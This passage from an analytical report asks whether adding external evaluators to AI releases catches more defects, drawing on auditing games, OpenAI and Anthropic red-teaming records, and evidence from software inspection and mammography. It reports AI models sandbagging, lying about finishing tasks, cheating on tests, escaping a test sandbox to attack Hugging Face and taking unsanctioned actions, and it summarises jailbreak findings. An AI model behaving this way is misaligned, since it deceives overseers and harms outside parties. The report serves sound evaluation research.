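Matching a single run with the best tools would take 43 runs with ordinary chat. That figure is very rough, since one success in 16 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 30%, but using a better method clearly beats repeating a weaker one a modest number of times here.

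Mixing methods can also help. Two of the behaviours were agreeing with users who are wrong, and withholding information from people who might harm animals. The agent ran 64 times on each behaviour with ordinary chat, and another 64 times with Petri's material. It caught the excessive agreement in 17 runs with ordinary chat and 41 with Petri, and the concern for animals in 60 and 37. From these counts we can work out how often different pairs of runs would succeed:

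| | Agrees with users | Protects animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with ordinary chat | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| One run with Petri | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Two runs with ordinary chat | 46% | Over 99% | 73% |
| Two runs with Petri | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

A single run does about equally well with either method. But adding a Petri run to a run with ordinary chat raises the average by 25 points, compared with only 13 for adding a second run with ordinary chat. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for choosing a second evaluator with different strengths. The benefit would usually be smaller, though, because Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours for how much the methods differed on them. The calculation also overstates how well all the pairs do, because it treats the four models with each behaviour as equally hard.

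### How well planted defects represent natural ones

A planted defect may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it with brief, narrow training, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. In the 2025 game, a few documents explained everything that was wrong with the model, and Anthropic doesn't expect real training data to make defects so easy to explain.

A planted defect may also be harder to find, because the researchers have deliberately trained the model to hide it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the objective from the original auditing game in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two questioning techniques had revealed something about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but both rates fell almost to zero on the copy. The researchers didn't rerun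 the game with human teams, so nobody knows whether three out of four teams would still have succeeded.

A detection rate on planted defects is therefore a poor guide to how many natural defects evaluators will miss. Comparisons between evaluators are probably more reliable, since all of them face the same defects, but the results can change with the type of training. On AuditBench's document-trained models with weaker concealment, tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

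Planting a defect can also fail, leaving a model that hardly shows the intended behaviour. An evaluator who misses that behaviour hasn't done anything wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed.

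Sheshadri and colleagues had the opposite problem. They introduced a defect by accident when a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training made some of their first models write the user's next message as well as their own. This happened in about 20% of the 11,060 transcripts checked. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they hadn't noticed the defect, an evaluator who reported it would have received no credit, even though it was real.

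Finally, people search differently when they know there is something to find. The four teams in the 2025 game knew something was wrong with the model and had to work out what. Evaluators of a real release don't know whether the model has a defect, and may stop after a week of normal answers. Developers could reduce this difference by planting defects in some real release tests, or by including clean models in tests with planted defects, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

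### Counting false alarms

Clean models also let evaluators count false alarms. None of AuditBench's 56 models is clean, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses per run without penalty. At ten guesses per run, sixteen pooled runs could produce 160 guesses, and somebody would have to check them all.

False alarms undermined an audit by UK AISI and its partners, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team was given five models. Two were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests. The other three were benign, but two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the team.

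In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly. It was more than 90% sure that each benign model was sandbagging. It recommended deploying only Cedar, which was one of the two sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It now caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it also cleared Oak, the sandbagger it had caught in the first phase. Its detection rate did not improve, at one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but false alarms fell from three to two. Later analysis suggested that with time for more training runs, the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared another benign model, so extra hours might have helped as much as an extra team.

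Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, can't give reliable detection rates. But the two phases illustrate what can happen when a developer pools evaluators' reports. If two teams had submitted these answers, and the developer had treated a model as suspect when either team flagged it, the teams would have caught both sandbaggers but also flagged all three benign models. The developer still wouldn't have known which models to worry about.

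Adding evaluators produces more false alarms, which is a problem unless somebody checks them. If each evaluator wrongly flags a clean model 10% of the time, and they err independently, at least one of five will flag it 41% of the time. A developer can check a reported jailbreak fairly easily by trying it. Suspected sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, is much harder to check, so a developer that hires more evaluators to look for it will also need more time for follow-up.

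## What the records of AI releases from 2025 and 2026 show

The main evidence of what evaluators missed in a real release is what people report after launch, because nobody plants defects in it for evaluators to find. For a few releases, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to compare the outside testing with those later reports. Here, each organisation counts as one evaluator, as does a group of specialists that the developer recruited itself.

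### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users, came out in July 2025. Most of the outside testers tried to get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has more detail about their results than OpenAI gave for later models:

| Evaluator | Effort and access | Findings | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
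| 16 specialists with biosafety-relevant PhDs | Hours unknown; early version of the product | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds | Patched them or decided the content was allowed |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities | Unknown |
| UK AISI | Four rounds; could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text | 7 universal attacks | Patched all 7 |

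These findings can't be meaningfully added together. Each submission was one or more conversations that a specialist thought OpenAI should see, and the specialists considered 69 of the 179 safe, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. One of UK AISI's seven universal attacks could also account for several of the 16 serious submissions. OpenAI doesn't report the overlap, or how many of the 16 it patched and how many it decided to allow.

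UK AISI probably found attacks that the others would have missed, because it could see how the safety monitor reasoned. But its first rounds were on a different system, OpenAI's o3 model with older safeguards, and OpenAI patched what UK AISI found between rounds. If the specialists came later, OpenAI had already blocked some of the easier attacks.

Several cybersecurity organisations looked for a different kind of defect, vulnerability to prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the pages an agent reads. OpenAI's staff did the same in parallel, and the company withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

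After launch, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within a day. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that knew both ordinary software security and AI agents.

This is the clearest case in these records of an evaluator finding defects that earlier testing had missed. It is weaker evidence for adding evaluators, because CAISI had already had early access to the agent. With more time before launch, CAISI might have caught them without any extra evaluator.

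### GPT-5

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI says its biological safeguards received more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns, in addition to UK AISI's work. UK AISI's dozen or more reports covered the safeguards of both GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, so outsiders cannot attribute them to one release.

UK AISI tested the whole product as well as the model, and found configuration mistakes that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Other reports led OpenAI to retrain the classifiers that flag dangerous content or to fix its policy enforcement. UK AISI judged that, by the end of the testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is plausible, because when OpenAI put two days of ChatGPT agent red-teaming through its normal enforcement process, its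 staff banned every active red-teamer.

Two AI security companies, NeuralTrust and SPLX, claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within about a day of its release. NeuralTrust's example was instructions for a petrol bomb, which the 5,000 hours of testing on biological weapons did not cover. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they gain from announcing them. At least some of the claimed jailbreaks were probably real defects under OpenAI's policies. If so, they count as undetected defects in the model as a whole, but not in its biological safeguards.

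The speed isn't surprising either, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. If one in 100,000 of 500 million users had spent an hour trying to break GPT-5 on its first day, together they would have matched the 5,000 hours.

### GPT-5.5

When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI was about as worried about hacking as about biology. UK AISI broke the model's safeguards against hacking in six hours, but then could not check the final version. The version OpenAI supplied for the check had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

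OpenAI's assurance about the final version covers only jailbreaks "from these campaigns", meaning the campaigns run by its other outside red-teamers. OpenAI made several updates after UK AISI's report, but it doesn't say whether anyone outside the company retried UK AISI's jailbreak on the final version. Retrying a known jailbreak takes much less time than finding a new one, so OpenAI would probably have learned more by giving UK AISI a working version and another day than by hiring another evaluator.

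Other evaluators found different problems because they ran different tests. Biology experts got the model to fail, but a separate classifier caught the serious cases. Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Somebody hired to find jailbreaks would have had no reason to try this. OpenAI published the result at launch, so this defect had not escaped detection.

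In July, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had cheated in 11.4% of runs on the institute's cybersecurity tests, by using shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 had cheated in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, so the behavior predates GPT-5.5. This cheating would count as the same defect as the lying that Apollo found if a single fix would stop both.

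Transformer reported that OpenAI also launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards around the time of the release. Participants in such bounties have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public may never learn what they found.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June 2026 and released it to the public in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) attributes the delay to requests from the US government, which reportedly approved the wider launch after additional testing. The record would also need to include any defects found in that testing.

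OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for this release as more intensive than for any earlier one. Some outsiders tested other things. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) covers Irregular's test of hacking ability, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* summarises METR's work on cheating. These were the main tests of Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models:

| Who tested | What they looked for | What they found | Position at public launch |
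|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated tools | Universal jailbreaks | At least one that worked | The best one no longer worked |
| Four private organisations | Universal jailbreaks for hacking and biology | Number unknown | OpenAI says it mitigated every finding |
| UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks | Some for hacking in every round | OpenAI had worked on each one; UK AISI expected more |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Slightly better than GPT-5.5 | Not a defect |
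| METR | Cheating on software tasks | A higher rate than for any other public model in the same test | Known |

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours. With all safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak it found initially let an attacker get the model to complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. After further fixes, the attack's success rate fell to zero. This is a good result against one attack, but the search provides little evidence about jailbreaks that the tools couldn't find.

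The four private organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, started testing on June 3 and continued for more than a month, so they were still testing when the first partners got the model. Any defect they found in early July would already have been in the preview but not in the public release. A study would need to decide in advance whether to count defects from the preview date or the public release date.

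OpenAI chose four organisations that had worked with it on many earlier launches. This saves time, since they already know its policies and can build on old techniques. All four had the same custom access, which showed them the monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The access was unusually good, but teams with the same access and long practice against the same company's safeguards may well miss the same defects.

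UK AISI had similar access plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

### What a fifth evaluator added

UK AISI was the fifth evaluator, counting only the outsiders who looked for jailbreaks. It found working jailbreaks that OpenAI had not yet blocked. It's unclear whether the other four had missed them, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many universal jailbreaks the four found, when they found them, or whether any matched UK AISI's.

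The four other organisations probably found universal jailbreaks too. Suppose a team as good as UK AISI's needs 10 hours on average to find one. The chance that it finds none in 40 hours is only about 2%, and the four organisations had over a month. So either they found some, or they were much less skilled than UK AISI, or they spent very few hours on hacking. If they found some, UK AISI mostly added more examples of a problem OpenAI already knew about. If they were less skilled, UK AISI's contribution came from its skill, and OpenAI might have done as well by replacing one of the four with UK AISI.

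UK AISI's access to the policy wording could also explain part of the difference. Somebody who knows exactly what a policy prohibits can write requests that only just break it. OpenAI could easily test this by giving the wording to two of the four private organisations next time and comparing their results with those of the other two.

The repeated rounds of testing may be more informative than the number of evaluators. After OpenAI worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks again. Unless the fixes failed, the later jailbreaks were new, which means the same evaluator provided the additional findings that people hope to get by hiring another.

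But fixing jailbreaks one at a time may not have protected the model much. Suppose there are 100 similar jailbreaks, and an attacker needs 10 hours on average to find one. If evaluators find 10 and the developer blocks those, the attacker needs about 11 hours. An increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak from one round of testing to the next would be better evidence of progress than a longer list of fixes. UK AISI seems to have seen such an increase for the biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI reports no such increase for GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking.

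Hacking may be harder to police than biological misuse. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in the company's own sets of difficult cases. The two sets aren't equally hard, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with UK AISI's successes in cyber. A fifth evaluator that tested only biology might have found nothing and made everyone more confident.

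OpenAI mitigated everything the four organisations found in GPT-5.6, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to turn up similar universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI published this forecast. It didn't remove any defects, but it is probably the most useful result in that part of the card for a customer deciding how far to rely on the safeguards.

### Reports after GPT-5.6's launch

Later in July, FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on GPT-5.6 Sol. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none of them was a universal jailbreak in any of the five subjects tested, including hacking. This is consistent with UK AISI's result because the two tests differed. FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and set what it calls a deliberately modest standard, while UK AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning about each attempt.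 If FAR.AI had been a sixth evaluator just before launch and had run the same attacks, it would presumably have found no universal jailbreak then either.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak days after UK AISI's forecast. It still counts as an escaped defect even though UK AISI expected a jailbreak, because UK AISI hadn't found this one. But if it had the same cause as a jailbreak UK AISI had already reported, it was a known defect that OpenAI had failed to fix properly.

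Other reports covered what the model did when no one was attacking it. UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests. This added little to what was known, because METR had already caught the model cheating and OpenAI had disclosed that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked for.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was much more serious. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor as the models involved. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability without guardrails when they got onto the internet and attacked the site. A study might count this as an escaped defect if it includes known problems that turn out to be far more severe, but someone would first have to show that the released version of Sol, with its safeguards, could do the same.

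In a similar incident during UK AISI's own tests, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI points out that the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

Four problems could therefore count as escaped defects: the jailbreak, the cheating, the break-in and the unsanctioned actions. The last three may share a cause. A strict judge could reject all four and a lenient one could accept them all, so the result of comparing GPT-5.6 with a release that had one fewer evaluator would depend mostly on the judge.

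The model also changed within a month. On August 6 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version in its coding tool, Codex, so a later report of a jailbreak in "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) describes the same safeguards as before and has no section on new outside tests of them. In OpenAI's own tests, the updated model did significantly worse on simulated conversations about self-harm than the ChatGPT model it replaced, though OpenAI saw no such decline in online trials. The five organisations that tested the July safeguards could not have caught a defect introduced in August.

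### Two groups against the same kind of safeguard

Anthropic has tested one kind of safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, with two groups of different sizes, counted by individual participant. These classifiers are filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme in which 183 people tried and failed to find one jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions. Of the 339 people who took part, four got answers to all eight. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what Anthropic called a borderline universal one, and two used different jailbreaks for different questions.

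It would be easy to conclude that a larger group found what a smaller one had missed. But much else had changed:

| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours in total | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per person | About 16 | About 11 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Who could take part | Invited people | Anyone |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
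| Safeguard | Prototype that refused many harmless requests | Revised version that refused far fewer |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

The change in the safeguard probably matters most. A filter that blocks many harmless requests usually blocks more attacks too, so the second group may have faced an easier target. The open invitation may also have attracted skilled people who were not in the first group. The number of participants rose by 85%, but the total hours they worked rose by less than 25%.

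The difference could also be due to chance. If people find a universal jailbreak once in every 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. That chance falls to 20% if we also count the borderline jailbreak. To learn whether more people help, Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same safeguard and the same questions.

### A release without UK AISI

None of the records above shows how the same release would have gone without one of its evaluators. UK AISI found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI patched them, so nobody can now learn whether OpenAI's own staff, FAR.AI or the 16 specialists would have found the same attacks later.

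Claude Mythos 5.1 seems to provide the missing comparison, because Anthropic did not let UK AISI test it before its release in September 2026. The institute had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One could count the defects people report in each version and attribute any increase to the lack of AISI testing.

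Comparing escaped defects in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wouldn't show the effect of UK AISI's absence, partly because the models differ. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. If Mythos 5.1 turned out to have fewer escaped defects, the most likely reason would be that Anthropic had improved the model, not that UK AISI was absent.

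UK AISI may also have helped make Mythos 5.1 safer, even though it had lost access and never tested that model. Weeks before losing access, it had reported 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in a test with the internet on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic responded by tightening its containment and monitoring.

Finally, few people can find defects in Mythos 5.1, because only selected US organisations vetted for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology can use it. UK AISI is skilled at finding defects, so excluding it reduces both the number reported and the number Anthropic fixes. A short list of reported defects could mean that the model is safe or that hardly anybody has examined it. Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model, did go through the three organisations' tests described earlier, but those tests covered safeguards against requests that Mythos 5.1 is partly meant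 to answer.

### What the developers chose to publish

Developers decide what goes into these records, and they make different choices each time. OpenAI's accounts of jailbreak testing by outsiders look like this:

| Release | Outside evaluators | Hours | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Mostly named | 40 for FAR.AI; otherwise unknown | 16 serious submissions, 3 partial vulnerabilities, 7 universal attacks |
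| GPT-5 | Partly named | Over 5,000, including internal work | More than a dozen reports from UK AISI, shared with ChatGPT agent |
| GPT-5.5 | Only UK AISI named | 6 for UK AISI's jailbreak; otherwise unknown | 1 universal jailbreak from UK AISI; otherwise unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Only UK AISI named | Unknown | Universal jailbreaks in every round from UK AISI; otherwise unknown |

Escaped defects can't be plotted against the number of evaluators, because the number of outside organisations is unclear for GPT-5.5. The findings can't show a trend either, since OpenAI reported submissions, then reports, then jailbreaks, while the main subject shifted from biology to hacking. Riskier models may also get more evaluators, which would make evaluators look harmful even if they helped.

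Some of the gaps are justified. A detailed list of attacks would help attackers, and UK AISI itself sometimes withholds results. But knowing how many hours each organisation worked, or how many of its findings were unique, probably wouldn't help an attacker. Leaving these figures out also lets a developer avoid revealing whether any of its evaluators found nothing.

OpenAI published UK AISI's most awkward findings and included an openly unfavourable forecast in the GPT-5.6 card at launch. These admissions are fairly credible because they don't help to sell the model. The claim that "all findings were mitigated" deserves less weight because OpenAI decided what counted as a finding and as mitigation.

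The GPT-5.6 card also contains forecasts that someone could check after launch. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to count the replies that broke its rules. It predicted that rule-breaking sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tested this method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from those in real use by a factor of 1.2.

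This is a good way to predict how often ordinary users will run into the kinds of defect OpenAI already looks for, but it can't predict a new universal jailbreak, because past conversations are unlikely to contain one. OpenAI says its research found such forecasts imperfect but highly correlated with what happened in real use. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method.

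## Evidence from software, medicine and environmental inspection

Nobody has released the same AI model both with and without an extra evaluator. Researchers in other fields have come closer to this comparison by varying the number of checkers or their independence, and some then counted the failures that came to light later. The checkers were people, teams, computer programs or audit firms, depending on the study.

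### More reviewers and more teams

In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, Schneider, Martin and Tsai planted a known number of faults in a document describing what a piece of software should do, then gave it to nine teams that worked independently. They used N-fold inspection, in which each of N teams inspects the whole document and somebody then merges their lists and removes the duplicates. The 1992 experiment confirmed, as a pilot study had suggested, that one team finds a fairly low share of the faults and that several teams' pooled lists contain many more.

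The experiment is good evidence that more teams with more total hours find more faults, but it can't show whether nine teams find more than one team given nine times as long.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, came closer to answering that. Over 18 months, professional developers at Lucent Technologies inspected 88 pieces of code, each about 300 lines long, from a compiler they were writing for a telephone switching system. Porter and colleagues randomly assigned each piece to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. They also drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

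| Comparison | Defects found per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| One team of two, against one team of one | More |
| One team of four, against one team of two | No significant difference |
| Two teams of one, against one team of one | More |
| Two teams of one, against one team of two | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two, against one team of two | No significant difference |
| Two teams of two, against one team of four | No significant difference |

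A second reviewer helped, whether on the same team or a separate one. Third and fourth reviewers added significantly to the cost without a clear benefit.

The median overlap between reviewers was zero in teams of both sizes, so duplicate findings don't explain the result. Reviewers in teams of four also found about as many defects each as reviewers in pairs, which means the larger teams should have found more in total.

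Porter and colleagues suspect that teams rejected real defects in their meetings. After the reviewers had read the code individually, each team met to decide which reports described real defects, and teams of four rejected a larger share of their members' reports than pairs did. Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted on their own were true defects, so a team had good reason to reject many reports and could easily reject a real defect among them. An AI developer receiving a growing number of reports from evaluators could make the same mistake.

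Porter and colleagues also tested having the code's author fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. With teams of two, this doubled the median time to finish an inspection, from about 10 working days to 20, although only four inspections used this arrangement. They found no convincing increase in defects detected to justify the delay.

Only 13 inspections used a team of four, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Reviewers also found 18 defects per thousand lines in the first three months but only 10 later, and Porter and colleagues dropped some arrangements early, including the single reviewer. The timing probably doesn't undermine the result for single reviewers, who did worse even though their code had, if anything, more defects to find. More seriously, the experiment counted only the defects that reviewers found. Porter and colleagues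 planned to follow the code through testing and use but didn't yet have those results.

### Code review and defects after release

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied post-release defects in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They compared the components (folders of code) within each release, and counted a defect whenever developers recorded a fix in the six months after the release.

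They measured review coverage and participation. Coverage is the share of changes to a component that anybody reviewed. Participation is how seriously people took the reviews, judged by whether anyone besides the author approved the change, whether anyone commented on it, and whether the approval came too quickly for a proper reading (more than 200 lines an hour). Their statistical models allowed for other things that predict defects, such as a component's size and its past defects.

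Components with lower review coverage tended to have more post-release defects, but coverage contributed significantly to the model in only two of the four releases. Components in which every change had been reviewed still had defects. In Qt 5.0, they made up 87% of the components with post-release defects and 90% of all components.

Review participation was a better predictor of defects. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five post-release defects for a typical component if at least 84% of its changes were approved only by the people who wrote them. These predictions are less precise than they appear because McIntosh and colleagues rounded every fraction up, so 0.1 defects became 1.

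In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) used the Qt data from a later, extended version of this study and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. They concluded that the review measures explained almost nothing that other measures didn't. Their full model explained 62% of the variation in post-release defects between the components of Qt 5.0, and the same model without the review measures explained 61%. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%.

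Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of variables. Components with many past defects also tend to be large, with many authors and changes, and a model can't reliably separate the effects of measures that rise and fall together. Researchers therefore drop some of these measures, and their choice affects the result. McIntosh's extended study left past defects out of its Qt 5.0 model as redundant. When Krutauz and colleagues kept them, they became the strongest predictor. The review measures that seemed to matter also changed from one release to the next.

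The two papers also address different questions. McIntosh and colleagues mainly tested whether review had a statistically significant link with defects, while Krutauz and colleagues tested how much it improved the prediction of defects. A statistically significant link may improve prediction only a little. Even in the 2014 model of Qt 5.0, removing review coverage worsened the fit far less than removing past defects, so the papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

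Krutauz and colleagues then used the data to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which measures depend directly on which others. In the network for all releases combined, only three measures had a direct link to post-release defects: past defects, size, and the number of people who had each written less than 5% of the changes. Review measures had only indirect links. For example, components with many past defects also tended to have many changes that nobody discussed. Poor review may therefore be more a sign of a troublesome component than a cause of its defects.

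But this doesn't show that review is useless. Suppose careful review prevented defects last year, and components with fewer past defects have fewer new ones this year. A model that holds past defects constant will then leave out that part of review's benefit. Krutauz and colleagues say they aren't trying to establish causes, and admit that some arrows in their network probably point the wrong way. One arrow runs from the number of reviewers to past defects, although it's more likely that past defects attract reviewers.

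A simple count of checks can be badly misleading. In Chrome 39, components with fewer than 10 reviews had an 18% chance of a post-release defect, and those with 36 or more had a 70% chance. This is presumably because busy, difficult code gets more reviews and has more defects, rather than because reviews cause defects. A plot of escaped defects against the number of evaluators for AI models could show the same pattern for the same reason.

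### Programs that fail together

Reviewers who never meet can still miss the same things. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with programs in place of reviewers. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each to write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

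Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. On 1,255 inputs, however, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 125.

Programs written at universities far apart still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

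Some of the shared mistakes were easy to explain. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one way that three points can lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Their result fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are harder for everyone.

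It would be wrong to conclude that a second program is a waste of money. From the published counts, we can work out how often two programs picked at random would both fail:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Two programs, both failing | 13 |
| Two programs, both failing, if independent | 0.4 |

A second program gave the right answer on about 98% of the inputs that the first got wrong, so it removed nearly all of the risk. Someone who assumed that the programs failed independently would still have underestimated their joint failures by a factor of more than 30, which matters a great deal in an aircraft. A second evaluator would help much less with AI models, because each evaluator misses a far larger share of the defects.

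Ron and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they repeated the experiment with coding agents. Programs written by different agents, or in different programming languages, still had strong clusters of shared failures. Yet about two thirds of the possible groups of three programs (11,844 of 17,296) never produced a wrong majority answer on a million inputs.

Both experiments used one small, precisely specified problem. The students' programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Other problems could have more or fewer parts that everyone gets wrong.

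### One reader or two in breast screening

In breast screening, interval cancers are a close counterpart to escaped defects. Doctors diagnose them after a woman's screening result was clear and before her next screening is due. Some were visible on the original X-rays, but the radiologists checking the images missed them. Others grew later, much as an update can introduce a defect after testing, so some interval cancers would occur even if radiologists missed nothing.

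Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 17 comparisons of two readers with one. Where the programme had a procedure for settling disagreements, two readers found about 8% more cancers and recalled about 6% fewer women for further tests. A second checker can therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses, provided somebody resolves the disagreements. But these figures count cancers found at screening, so they are only indirect evidence about the cancers that readers missed.

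A Dutch study, *Blinded Double Reading Yields a Higher Programme Sensitivity than Non-blinded Double Reading at Digital Screening Mammography* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), kept the number of readers at two and varied their independence. The second reader could see the first reader's decision one month and was blinded to it the next. The programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, and the researchers followed all the women for two years to find interval cancers.

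| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 83% | 76% |

Blinding the second reader to the first reader's result led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women and 0.6 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), but also four or five more recalls. This is probably the best direct evidence that making checkers more independent, without adding more of them, reduces the number of defects they miss.

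The Dutch study alternated conditions by month instead of randomising individual women, and the difference in cancers found at screening could by itself have been chance. In Cymek's laboratory version of the task, letting the second inspector see the first one's marks made little difference. The Dutch study should still carry more weight, because it used professional radiologists and real patients.

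### Replacing a reader with AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden instead tested using one human reader rather than two for most mammograms. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. One radiologist then read the mammograms scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

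| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

*The Lancet* published the interval cancer results in January 2026. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It does show that the programme could drop the second radiologist in most cases without missing many more cancers.

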